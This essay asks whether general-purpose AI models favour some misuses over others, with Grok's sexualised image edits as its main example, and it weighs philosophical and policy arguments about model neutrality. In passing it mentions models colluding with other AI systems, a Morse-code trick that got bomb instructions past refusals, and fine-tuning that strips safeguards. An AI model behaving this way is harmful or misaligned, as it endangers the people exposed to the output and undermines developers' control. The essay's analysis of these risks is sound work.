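# Do general-purpose AI models favour some misuses over others, and should governance reflect it?

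## What it would mean for a model to have a use tendency

General-purpose AI models learn from very broad data and can do many kinds of task, where earlier AI systems mostly did one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of such AI's capabilities and risks, gives as an example OpenAI's GPT-5, which handles text, images and audio. People use these models to draft letters, write software and edit pictures, and a minority use them to defraud, harass or attack others. People disagree about how much the models themselves contribute to this misuse. Some hold that a model is a tool and only its users decide whether it does harm, while others hold that a model can have a *use tendency*, a lasting feature that makes some uses more likely than others given the same users.

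Two requests show why these views are appealing. An office worker asks a model to write an urgent email telling a colleague to approve an invoice by five o'clock. Another person uploads a photograph of a stranger and asks the model to edit out her clothes.

Whether the email does harm depends almost entirely on how it is used and on facts the model doesn't have, such as who sends it and whether the invoice is real. A fraudster could ask for the same words to use in a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into handing over money or passwords. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rulebook for its models, makes the point more generally, saying that the assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows what the user intends or what will happen to the output.

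The request about the photograph is harmful whoever sends it, unless the woman has consented, and people seldom have such consent from strangers. The user still chose to ask, so the slogan is not false. But the outcome also depends on the model. Some models return such a picture and others refuse, as The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reported of xAI's chatbot Grok and three of its rivals.

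### Abilities, defaults and propensities

Undressing the stranger is *misuse*: use of a model by a person to cause harm that the law or ordinary morality condemns.

A model's *capability* is what someone can get it to do by trying hard. Its *default behaviour* is what it does with an ordinary request under the settings its developer ships. The two can differ widely. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. Presumably the system refused the same question in plain English, which would make refusal its default even though it had the capability to answer. A milder example is OpenAI's guidance that its models should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without first making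 the user justify the venture. OpenAI uses "default" only for behaviour that users and developers can override, and puts hard rules in a separate category. Here the term covers both, because hard rules also determine what the model does as shipped.

A *propensity* is a model's systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It can find the best allocation when those factors are absent, so the problem is not a lack of skill.

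Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also distinguish propensities from capabilities mathematically. In a standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the probability changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a hill, so success is likely only when θ, now the strength of the propensity, lies between a lower and an upper limit. One of their test questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. A very cautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both miss the 50% chance of $30, which is worth the most on average, at $15. In tests on six families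 of language models, propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

Willingness to help is plausibly also best at a moderate level, because a model that is too willing will generate fake nude images of a stranger, while one that is not willing enough will refuse to help with an invoice.

Finally, an *affordance* is a possibility for action that an artefact and its setting offer a user. An "edit" button under every photograph on a social network is an affordance. The model behind the button can make the same edit through a programming interface, but with more effort from the user. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (*AI Act Documents*) uses similar terms, listing capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk. It uses "affordances" more loosely, to include a model's access to tools and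 the way its developer releases it. The list also includes the number, capacity and motivation of the people who might misuse the model.

### Where the abilities and the defaults come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through a network of simple connected units. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve its performance. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with a broad range of abilities, from grammar and chemistry to depicting how cloth hangs on a body. Developers don't choose these abilities one by one, although they can filter some dangerous material out of the data beforehand.

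Post-training takes less computation and a good deal of human labour. Developers train the base model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. Much of how a model responds, including its refusal of certain requests, comes from this stage. Developers then build a product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such systems may also have a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A refusal can therefore come from the model's weights or from a filter, and the user may not be able to tell which.

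So pretraining supplies abilities and the later stages supply defaults, but only roughly, because since early 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. One model can also exist in many versions with different defaults. The *AI Act Documents* say that evaluators should be able to test a "helpful-only" version, which has few or no safeguards, where one exists. A claim about a model's tendencies therefore has to specify the version and the product.

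A claim that a model has a use tendency also has to include how lasting the tendency is, because a model's abilities are harder to remove than the way it has been trained to respond. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and according to the *Singapore Consensus*, a few dozen steps of training on harmful data are often enough to undo the best available protections against tampering.

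### Four things that "built-in tendency" can mean

A claim that a model has a built-in tendency towards some use may be about its designers' intentions. That claim is easy to establish for an app whose maker advertises it for undressing people in photographs, but much harder for a general-purpose model. OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", which doesn't specify any particular use. A model can also be very useful for causing a harm that its designers never had in mind.

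The claim may instead be that the model reduces the time, money or skill that a use takes, whatever anybody intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports that most philosophers of technology accept something like this about artefacts in general. Artefacts have functions or affordances, so people can use them for some goals but can use them for others only with difficulty or not at all. The model need not have a mind for this to be true. The entry warns against conflating the ideas that technologies carry values, that they shape what people do and that they are moral agents, since one can hold that a device encourages some actions without thinking it is an agent. Claims of this kind need a comparison between uses, because a model that cut the time, money and skill needed for every task to a tenth would not favour any of them in this sense.

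A third meaning is that the model complies with requests for a use by default. Testers can check this by sending the same requests to several models and counting the refusals. Two models with identical abilities may refuse very different numbers of requests.

Or the claim may be that the model does harm unasked. The biased staff planner is such a case, and the EU chapter's list of propensities includes more alarming ones, among them "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. Nobody is misusing the planner, since the manager wanted a good allocation and got a skewed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the two problems, using "malicious use" for people who intentionally cause harm and "misalignment" for an AI's propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms. Harm that no user sought matters to the question of misuse only where it bears on the other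 claims, for example if the training that made a model careless of third parties also made it more likely to help someone hurt them.

An image model might be capable of undressing people in photographs with little effort from the user, yet refuse requests to do so, and its designers might never have considered this use. The model has a "built-in tendency" toward this misuse if the term refers to how easy the model could make it, but not if it refers to what the designers intended or which requests the model complies with.

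### A way of counting

Cost and compliance act at different steps on the way to a harmful act. A simple formula keeps the steps apart. It is this reference's own device, not a result from the literature:

Harmful acts of one kind = people with the motive × chance they try × chance the model complies × chance of success

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened. A model has a tendency towards a harm if it raises this product by a much larger factor than it raises legitimate uses, for the same people with the same motives. The increase is measured from what people could already do with older means, following the idea of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Older software does not usually refuse anyone, so its chance of compliance is 100%.

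The numbers below are invented. They set two harms beside a legitimate use of much the same ability.

| Use | Means | People with the motive | Try | Complies | Succeeds | Acts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing a stranger's photograph | Editing software | 100,000 | 1% | 100% | 20% | 200 |
| | AI model | 100,000 | 20% | 80% | 90% | 14,400 |
| Ordinary photo editing | Editing software | 1,000,000 | 20% | 100% | 50% | 100,000 |
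| | AI model | 1,000,000 | 50% | 100% | 90% | 450,000 |
| Breaking into a company's network | Older tools | 10,000 | 5% | 100% | 2% | 10 |
| | AI model | 10,000 | 5% | 100% | 6% | 30 |
| Testing one's own network | Older tools | 50,000 | 20% | 100% | 30% | 3,000 |
| | AI model | 50,000 | 20% | 100% | 90% | 9,000 |

Undressing people in images rises 72-fold and ordinary image editing 4.5-fold, so on these figures the model has a marked tendency towards undressing. Most of the increase comes from more attempts, because the job used to take an evening and some skill and now takes a one-sentence prompt. Break-ins and the tests owners run to find their own weak points both triple, so the model has no tendency towards break-ins in the sense defined.

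The 20 extra break-ins still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that risk usually means the probability of an undesirable event multiplied by its effect. The formula for a use tendency counts acts without weighing their effects, so a model with no tendency can still be dangerous.

Now suppose the developer changes the defaults so that the image model complies with 2% of requests to undress strangers. The number of these acts done with the model falls to 360. Some of the people it turns away will go back to editing software, which adds at most 200 acts. Even then, the harm has grown less than threefold, while ordinary editing has grown 4.5-fold. The model no longer has a tendency towards this misuse, although it is as able to undress strangers as before.

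The same remedy helps little in the network case if the model cannot tell an intruder from an owner. Refusing half of all such requests would send half the intruders and half the owners back to older tools, halving each group's gain from the model.

One weakness of this method is that its factors affect one another, since fewer people will try a model known for refusing, and a determined user will reword a request until something works. Another is that the result can depend on which legitimate use is chosen for comparison, and that choice is a judgement. Computer break-ins look neutral when compared with security testing, but might not when compared with programming as a whole.

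Still, the formula helps show where the main positions differ. Those who regard models as neutral tools emphasise the number of people with the motive and their decision to act on it. People who think that tools encourage the uses they make easy reply that the tool affects that decision. In the photograph example, the share who try rises from 1% to 20% although nobody's motives change. Those who locate the risk in the setting emphasise users' motives and the chance of success, which depends on whether the company has patched its network or the colleague telephones to check the invoice. Those who think trained models have dispositions of their own emphasise the chance that the model complies. The *Singapore Consensus* gives this last view some support when it says that nobody can judge how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm without also assessing the system's propensity to use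 it.

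## The view that models are neutral tools and users bear the blame

In early January 2026, people were complaining that xAI's chatbot Grok was making sexualised pictures of real people, including children, at the request of users of the social network X. A user called DogeDesigner defended Grok in a post of 3 January, reproduced by the news site BestMediaInfo. The user wrote that criticising Grok is "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", because the person holding the pen decides what to write. Elon Musk, who founded xAI and owns X, replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X's safety team repeated the warning. X seemed to be planning to remove offending users instead of updating Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) (CSAM is child sexual abuse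 material).

On this view, harmful pictures are made because people want them and choose to ask for them. Philosophers call the general claim the value-neutrality thesis. It holds that a technology is neither good nor bad, and that moral judgement applies only to its uses. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, but Boaz Miller notes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that it remains common among the public and developers. The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave an unusually full defence of it in 2014.

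### Pitt's argument

Miller reconstructs Pitt as arguing that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, Pitt's argument goes, people could identify those values empirically from the artefacts, but they cannot.

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. He is a pragmatist, meaning roughly that he thinks a distinction must make a practical difference to mean anything. This helps explain why he insists that values be identifiable, since a value nobody could detect could hardly motivate anyone.

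His main example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that Robert Moses had built racism into the parkways he planned on Long Island, near New York. According to Winner, Moses deliberately made the overpasses too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt imagines a drawing of one of these overpasses and challenges his opponents to point to the value in it. The clearance above the road is one of many distances in the drawing, along with others such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them a human value and the rest engineering. A value has no colour or weight, so inspecting the bridge's stone and pavement would not reveal one either.

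Pitt adds that the same object can mean different things to different people. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see a route to a professional career, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain. An object's effects are not a reliable guide to its values either. If bus makers had responded to the low bridges by selling lower buses, Black passengers would have reached the beach regardless of what Moses wanted.

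Pitt accepts that values enter technology in one sense. An engineer considering a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling has to decide how much evidence of its safety is enough, which depends on how the engineer weighs money against safety. But Pitt considers this point trivial, because every human decision involves such judgements. A follower of Pitt could likewise say that an AI developer's choice of which requests to refuse reflects the developer's values but puts none in the model.

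Winner's story may not be true. Sybren Heyndels recounts in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) that Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and that Bernward Joerges disputed Caro's evidence in 1999. Heyndels thinks the philosophical point survives, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and the mere possibility of a racist bridge would refute that. The facts matter more to anyone asking what a particular bridge did, or what a particular AI model does, because an imaginary case cannot answer that.

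### The replies of Miller and Heyndels

Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. He defines a value more broadly, as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, and argues that an artefact can embody a value that people fail to recognise. If Winner is right about the overpasses, they worked partly because they provoked less opposition than an openly political restriction would have. Heyndels replies that people can still identify a value that is hard to notice, and that Miller gives no example of one they couldn't. That seems correct, so critics of Pitt have to show that people can identify values in artefacts.

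Miller looks for the reason behind a design feature. Some city benches, for instance, have bars between the seats to stop homeless people from sleeping on them. His general principle is that an artefact embodies a value if it has a function that carries that value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have "no other reasonable justification". The furnaces of the Nazi death camps seem to meet these conditions. Miller cites the philosopher Eric Katz, who pointed out that they had extra chambers to speed up the burning and, unlike ordinary crematoria, did not keep the ashes of different people apart.

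Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values built into objects outlast the people who put them there. Racial attitudes in America have changed greatly since Moses's day, but his bridges still stand. This argument fits models with published weights, which a developer cannot recall, better than models that a developer hosts and can change. For example, Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* that after xAI tightened Grok's moderation, one user complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that an image and prompts that had previously produced videos no longer did.

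Heyndels thinks Pitt can still answer Miller. Pitt can agree that a danger sign needs reflective paint to do its job and still insist that the paint is only paint. Heyndels thinks the mistake is to describe artefacts as mere physical objects. A hammer can be bad and a car can malfunction, but physics has no concept of a bad hammer or a malfunction, so a proper description of an artefact has to include its function and the intentions behind it. People discover functions and intentions empirically, as when historians argue over the evidence about Moses's intentions or biologists work out what organs do. If we can find out that a bench is meant to keep homeless people away, we can find a value in it.

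This is the better reply. By Pitt's standard, the drawing would not contain a bridge either, only lines and numbers. Pitt can still say that the intentions belong to Moses, not the bridge, but then the two sides differ little, because Heyndels also holds that people, not artefacts, are responsible. Heyndels mainly adds that makers are responsible as well as users.

### Models without a single function

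Unlike bridges, benches and furnaces, general-purpose models do not have narrow purposes. An image model that can undress a stranger in a photograph must have learned how skin, bodies and cloth look, and those abilities can reasonably be justified by many other uses, such as fashion and medical illustration. Miller's principle therefore does not show that the model embodies contempt for women, or that it is neutral, because Miller offers the principle only as a sufficient condition for embodying a value.

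The principle may apply to particular features of a product. Novak writes that when Gizmodo tested Grok's "spicy mode" in August 2025, the bot undressed women more easily than men. xAI could perhaps justify an adult mode as a way to make fiction for adults, but it would struggle to justify that difference, even if nobody at the company chose it. Miller allows for unintended cases, such as an HP camera whose face tracking followed a white woman but not a Black man. He thinks such failures may reveal the makers' tacit judgements about their users. A finding of this kind would apply to Grok and not to image models in general, just as Moses's low clearances are not a feature of overpasses in general.

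Heyndels is more useful here because he recognises several kinds of function. One is what the designers intended, which for a general-purpose model is hardly more specific than helping users. Another is what users intend. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite for killing people, but that use helps explain why dynamite continued to exist. Heyndels suggests that if most uses of an artefact depart morally from its original purpose, the value it embodies changes too. But a rule about most uses doesn't account for misuse that makes up a small share of the total. If 99 in 100 requests are for letters and code, the model still looks good under this rule, however many fake nude images of strangers it produces in response to the rest.

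Heyndels also describes functions that nobody intended, where an artefact contributes to some larger system, such as a pattern of social inequality. An image model that many people use to humiliate women could have a function of this kind. But nearly everything has such functions, and Heyndels concedes that the notion is extremely inclusive. In his example, a water bottle contributes to the global economy. By the same reasoning, word processors contribute to fraud. To separate the image model from the word processor, one has to compare added harm with added legitimate use, which is the comparison that defines a use tendency.

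Testers can make that comparison by counting refusals, and researchers by counting pictures, without finding a value in a model's weights. A use tendency would therefore meet Pitt's demand for something empirically identifiable. Pitt could accept that a model multiplies fake nudes and still deny that it contains any values, so his argument, even if it succeeds, leaves open whether models favour some misuses over others.

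### Neutrality as a claim about blame

Another version of the thesis concerns who is at fault rather than where values are. The philosopher David Morrow formulates it in order to argue against it. It holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if vicious preferences affect how people use it, or if decent people use it in ignorance. A preference is vicious if someone deserves condemnation merely for having it, such as a wish to see an innocent person harmed. The standard of decency is low, so people who are selfish or impatient in everyday ways usually still count as decent.

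The argument for this view starts from the claim that an invention affects the world only when someone uses it or when others react to the prospect of its use. If a use does harm on balance, either the user knew it would and wanted a bad outcome, which is vicious, or the user didn't know, and ignorance explains the harm. Thalidomide, the anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects, is an example of harm through ignorance, since the people who made and took it may have been decent. The argument doesn't depend on what the invention is, so it applies to AI models as much as to drugs.

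Even a gas chamber does not refute this thesis. An innocent use for one is hard to imagine, but the thesis does not require one. The murders depended on the vicious preferences of Hitler and his subordinates, without which nobody would have built the chambers. Miller argues that if death camps were neutral, they would need good uses as well as bad ones, and engineers would have to weigh the two. That may count against the claim that artefacts have no moral character, but not against a thesis that is only about who is to blame for the harm. A counterexample would be an artefact with which decent people who understand what they are doing still do more harm than good.

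The weakest step in the argument is the inference from knowing that an act will do harm to wanting that harm. People can foresee a bad result, dislike it and still go ahead for other reasons. Morrow uses an economic model to argue that new technology can lead decent people to do this.

Using a model to undress a stranger in a photograph differs from such cases, since the user either wants to wrong the woman or does not care about wronging her. The user is therefore to blame for every such act, as the thesis holds. But the model may still have a marked tendency towards this misuse, as in the invented figures given earlier, and a user can be fully to blame for an act that would not have happened with a different model. Knowing who is to blame does not help a developer estimate how many such acts a change to the model would prevent.

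Blaming the user also does not clear everyone else. Pitt worries that people who say machines have values are looking to excuse their own conduct, but Miller replies that arms companies and dealers use the claim of neutrality for the same purpose. Miller gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at the Nuremberg trials as having dealt only with technical matters. Speer later wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work, and that they had no scruples about it because technology seemed morally neutral.

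### The argument from breadth

Defenders of AI models may also argue that a tool that can do anything favours no particular use, an argument that would not work for a gas chamber. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, supplies the main premise in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He describes models as mathematical functions that turn one set of numbers into another, and as general-purpose computing devices. He argues that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm, just as nobody could build a computer that can't be used to email a blackmail threat. In an April 2024 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Howard made the same comparison with web browsers, calculators and word processors.

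Howard is right that nobody can make a general-purpose model proof against misuse, but that does not mean the model helps equally with everything. A tool can be broad, in that it helps with many tasks, without being even, in that it makes each one easier by a similar amount. Computers can assist with almost any task, but they cut the cost of copying a film to nearly nothing and reduced the cost of building a house much less. A pen is fairly even, since a threat takes about as much ink and effort to write as a letter of thanks. Finding out whether a model is nearly as even requires measurement.

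The comparison with a pen also fails because Grok fulfils some requests and refuses others, under rules that xAI can revise. Musk later said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that xAI would fix the bug immediately if hostile prompts got round this, TechRadar reported. He also argued, correctly, that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, and in that respect it is like a pen. But according to a January 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, what Grok produces on X results from specific design decisions by xAI's executives and engineers.

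### Regulating uses and not models

Supporters of this view usually want to regulate what people do with AI and leave the development of models alone, or, in Howard's slogan, "Regulate usage, not development". He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most advanced models. Many of its authors had links to OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that if nobody can make a model safe, the only way to prevent its misuse is to keep the public away from the model itself and offer a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Only a few companies, and anyone who stole the models from them, would then have full access, and he considers that imbalance of power a grave danger in itself.

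He would instead hold people liable for the harm they do with AI, regulate high-risk applications such as those in medicine, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. If it turned out that someone could make a dangerous pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he would secure the printers, which he thinks is a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers.

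Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, made a similar case in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter against California's Senate Bill 1047. As Ng described the bill, the builder of a large model might be liable if someone used it to do very serious harm, such as $500 million in damage. He compared models to electric motors, which go into blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs. A law that made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use might stop some bombs, he argued, but it would also cost us the blenders and the dialysis machines. He wanted regulators to look at applications, because nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. (He credits the idea that safety belongs to applications to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.)

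Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but said he supported its safety objectives, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Howard had warned that liability for general-purpose tools would mean only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them. Brookings points out that the bill covered only the largest developers and exempted small startups and academics, so this warning applied less to it than it might seem. Brookings still considers whether to regulate development or use a genuine disagreement in the debate.

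Howard and Ng give good reasons not to make developers guarantee that nobody will misuse their models, but weaker reasons for ignoring differences between models. Ng writes that beneficial uses of AI vastly outnumber harmful ones, which could be true even if a particular model increased one kind of harm far more than anything useful. Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does no harm until someone uses it, but the same reasoning would clear the developer of a nerve agent. Their case is strongest for models with public weights, since the developer has little control over what the model does once other people retrain it.

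Grok on X is different because xAI runs the model, sets its defaults and offers it inside a social network where users can publish the results at once. It is an application in Ng's terms, closer to the blender than to the motor, and a model in use in Howard's. Regulators could therefore act against it under a policy of regulating uses. The comparison with a pen goes further than either Ng or Howard does, because it implies that the application is not to blame either.

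xAI has since taken a version of that defence to court. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to create child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. According to Novak, the company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" in its complaint, and also describes the safeguards it has built to prevent illegal content. It accuses the man of having "designed misleading prompts" to get what he wanted, as Tech Brew reports. These claims fit together badly, since nobody needs to mislead a pen. Meanwhile xAI is itself a defendant in lawsuits that make the opposite argument about who is responsible for what Grok produces, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out.

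## The view that tools make some uses cheaper and so more likely

Morrow's case against the neutrality of technology rests on the idea that a new tool can change what people do without changing what they are like. In his model, people weigh the benefits of an action against its drawbacks. He doesn't assume that they are villains or that artefacts have minds.

### Morrow's model

Morrow counts anything as an invention if it lets some people reach a goal more efficiently than before, or reach one that used to be impossible. He treats an impossible goal as one with an infinite cost, so every invention lowers the cost of something. He counts time, effort and discomfort as costs, as well as money. A microwave oven lowers the cost of cooking some foods. The internet lowers the emotional cost of moving far from family and of saying hurtful things to strangers.

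When a goal starts to take less time or money, it also takes less relative to the alternatives, and economists expect people to pursue it more, other things being equal. Morrow gives the example of Iris, who loves musical theatre and lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show takes her nine hours, six of them travelling, while seeing a show at the community theatre takes three hours in all. Then a high-speed train cuts the journey to New York to an hour each way.

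Suppose Iris values the Broadway show at 10 points and the local one at 5, and each hour of travel takes away 1 point (the numbers are invented). Before the train, the trip takes six hours, so Broadway is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and she chooses the local show. With the train, it takes two hours, so Broadway is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and she goes to New York, though her tastes haven't changed. Someone who minded travel half as much would have gone to Broadway anyway, and someone who minded it three times as much would still stay local. So the train changes the behaviour only of people near the margin, and their number depends on the population.

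Morrow stresses that the train doesn't force Iris to go or change her psychology. She needn't be selfish for the model to apply, since she can value other people's welfare. In the model, an invention can also make a goal harder to reach for people who never use it. When large farms adopted a mechanical tomato harvester, prices fell, and a small farmer had to pick more tomatoes by hand to earn the same hundred dollars.

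Unlike Iris, the crews in Morrow's fishing example do harm others. A fleet with traditional gear can hardly exhaust a large fishery, but an industrial fleet easily can. All the crews would be better off in the long run if everyone took only as much as the stock could replace. But once enough boats exceed their share, a crew that holds back gives up fish this year without saving the stock, because the others will deplete it anyway. So every crew keeps fishing, and they all end up worse off than before the industrial gear arrived. The crews may understand what is happening, and they only want to make a living. Morrow concludes that an invention can do harm on balance even when its users are neither vicious nor ignorant, which the neutrality thesis about blame denies.

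He makes a similar argument about impatience. Television made evenings at home more immediately enjoyable, so people who give too little weight to the future gave up things like learning an instrument, which would have been more rewarding in the long run.

A defender of neutrality can reply that selfishness and impatience are vices too. Morrow answers that morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, especially when one crew's restraint would achieve almost nothing. And if these failings are vices, nearly everyone has them, so blaming them for a technology's effects would be like blaming human biology for the effects of a toxic insecticide. In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher is only partly persuaded, because he thinks a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. That seems right,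 so the thesis about blame may survive the example in a weaker form, but the fish stock collapses whether or not the crews are at fault.

### An example with an AI model

Unlike the fishermen, most people who misuse an AI model intend something they know to be wrong. Morrow sketches an extension of his model for such cases. He supposes that people have a limited aversion to acting unethically, which reduces the value they place on the unethical option. An invention that makes the unethical option easier can then lead some people to choose it when their aversion would previously have stopped them.

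In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 restaurant owners could each bring in $120 by posting 50 fake reviews of their own restaurant. Writing the reviews by hand takes five hours, which costs an owner $100 at $20 an hour. With an AI model it takes half an hour, or $10. Owners have scruples and fear getting caught, and the gain they would need to overcome this varies evenly from $0 to $200. Without the model, the gain after labour is $20, so only the 100 owners who need less than that will post. With the model, the gain rises to $110, and 550 post.

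The owners could also use the model to answer 50 real reviews. Suppose this takes the same time, and its value varies evenly across owners from $0 to $200.

| | Cost in time | Owners who post fake reviews | Owners who answer real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $100 | 100 | 500 |
| With the model | $10 | 550 | 950 |

The model reduces the effort of both jobs by the same amount, yet fake reviews rise 5.5-fold and honest replies only 1.9-fold. By the definition of a use tendency, the model favours fake reviews. This happens because tedium was deterring most of the owners who were willing to cheat, while half of all owners already thought honest replies worth the trouble. A model that made every task easier to the same degree could still increase some misuses more than legitimate uses. This is another problem for the argument that a very broad tool favours nothing.

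The example could easily come out differently. If every owner's scruples were worth more than $110, nobody would post fakes with or without the model. Refusals would also matter. If getting round them lengthened the task from half an hour to two and a half hours, 200 of the 550 would give up. The calculation also assumes that scruples stay fixed, although they may weaken when people delegate wrongdoing to a machine. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments on delegating to AI.

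### Options and invitations

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers describe much the same process without the arithmetic. They use the term *action scheme* for the set of actions open to a person in a given situation, each more or less attractive. Artefacts change both which actions are available and how attractive they are. A speed bump still lets a driver go fast, but makes doing so less attractive to anyone who cares about the car. A woman who hates her husband and is driving his precious car might speed up. An action's attractiveness therefore depends on the user's intentions and social position as well as on the object, and designers often misjudge it. Energy-saving light bulbs, for example, seem to have led people to leave the lights on for longer because doing so had become cheap.

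Their account adds to Morrow's because an option that a person doesn't know about is not in that person's action scheme. Many people own smartphones with functions they have never discovered. An "edit" button under every photograph could therefore increase misuse by giving people the idea, even if they could always have made the same edit by other means. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, also treat adding options and changing the costs of decisions as separate ways in which technology affects morality. They note that artefacts can remove options too. A lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the car removes an option, usually because someone earlier had the option of installing it.

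On Morrow's view, a gun makes shooting easier for someone who is otherwise unchanged. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further, arguing that it also changes the situation for the people in it. In a passage quoted by Miller, he writes that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman and the person opposite a potential victim. When one person shoots another, he argues, agency lies in the combination of gun and shooter and not exclusively in either. Illies and Meijers accept that artefacts shape behaviour but reject the idea of shared agency, pointing out that we do not send the pistol to prison along with the murderer.

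Miller has a different worry, that people experience the same object differently. During about three years of non-combat military service, he carried an M-16 rifle, which felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller asks which experience is more valid.

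A survey of visitors to gun shows suggests that Miller's case is not unusual. *Exposure to Firearms May Not Elicit Aggressive Reactions* (Ridge, Hawk and McCombs, 2022) found that people with permits to carry concealed guns scored lower on aggressive thoughts, and target shooters scored lower on hostile emotion. Long familiarity may have made guns less exciting to them, but calmer people may also be more likely to take up target shooting.

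A claim about likelihood does not require either experience to be the valid one. Guns could leave most soldiers unmoved and still make shootings more common by affecting a few people like the young Canada. Descriptions of experience cannot establish that they do. Psychologists have tested something close to Verbeek's idea by asking whether people who hold a gun are more inclined to report seeing one, and early experiments suggested that they are. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* describes those experiments as too small and reports a new randomised trial, which did not find the same bias but did find an effect in an analysis of accuracy and reaction times.

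### Floridi's double charge

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argues that technology looks neutral but isn't. In OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023), he compares two balls at rest. No force acts on the first. Two equal forces push the second from opposite sides, and it will roll as soon as one grows stronger. Floridi thinks all technologies are like the second ball, or "double-charged". People design them with some uses and users in mind, so forces always push them towards both good and evil.

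A tool often makes one use easier than another, as when a blunt butter knife spreads well but is of little use for killing, or a bayonet kills easily but spreads badly. Designers can change how easy each use is, for example by making a gun that fires only for verified users.

Floridi distinguishes this idea from dual use, by which he means having both civilian and military applications. Whether a technology is dual-use is a factual question, and answering it doesn't settle the technology's double charge, which is an ethical question. Two people can agree that nuclear power is dual-use but disagree about its charge. A supporter of nuclear weapons may think nuclear power does more good than evil in both civilian and military use, while an environmentalist may think it does more evil even in civilian use.

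Floridi thinks AI leans strongly towards good, like a Swiss Army knife and unlike a bayonet, but he offers no measurement of this. Morrow's idea of costs gives the claim some content, since a bayonet leans towards harm largely because it makes stabbing so much easier than spreading butter. However, each use has its own cost, so AI could lean towards good overall while making the cost of one kind of harm fall steeply. Floridi does say that harmful uses are exceptions for designers to correct, and to do that they would have to look at those uses one by one.

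### The evidence on weapons

If the mere sight of a gun made people more aggressive, tools would affect behaviour in ways besides making some actions easier. Psychologists have been looking for this "weapons effect" since 1967, when Leonard Berkowitz ran a laboratory experiment in which people gave electric shocks in the presence of a rifle.

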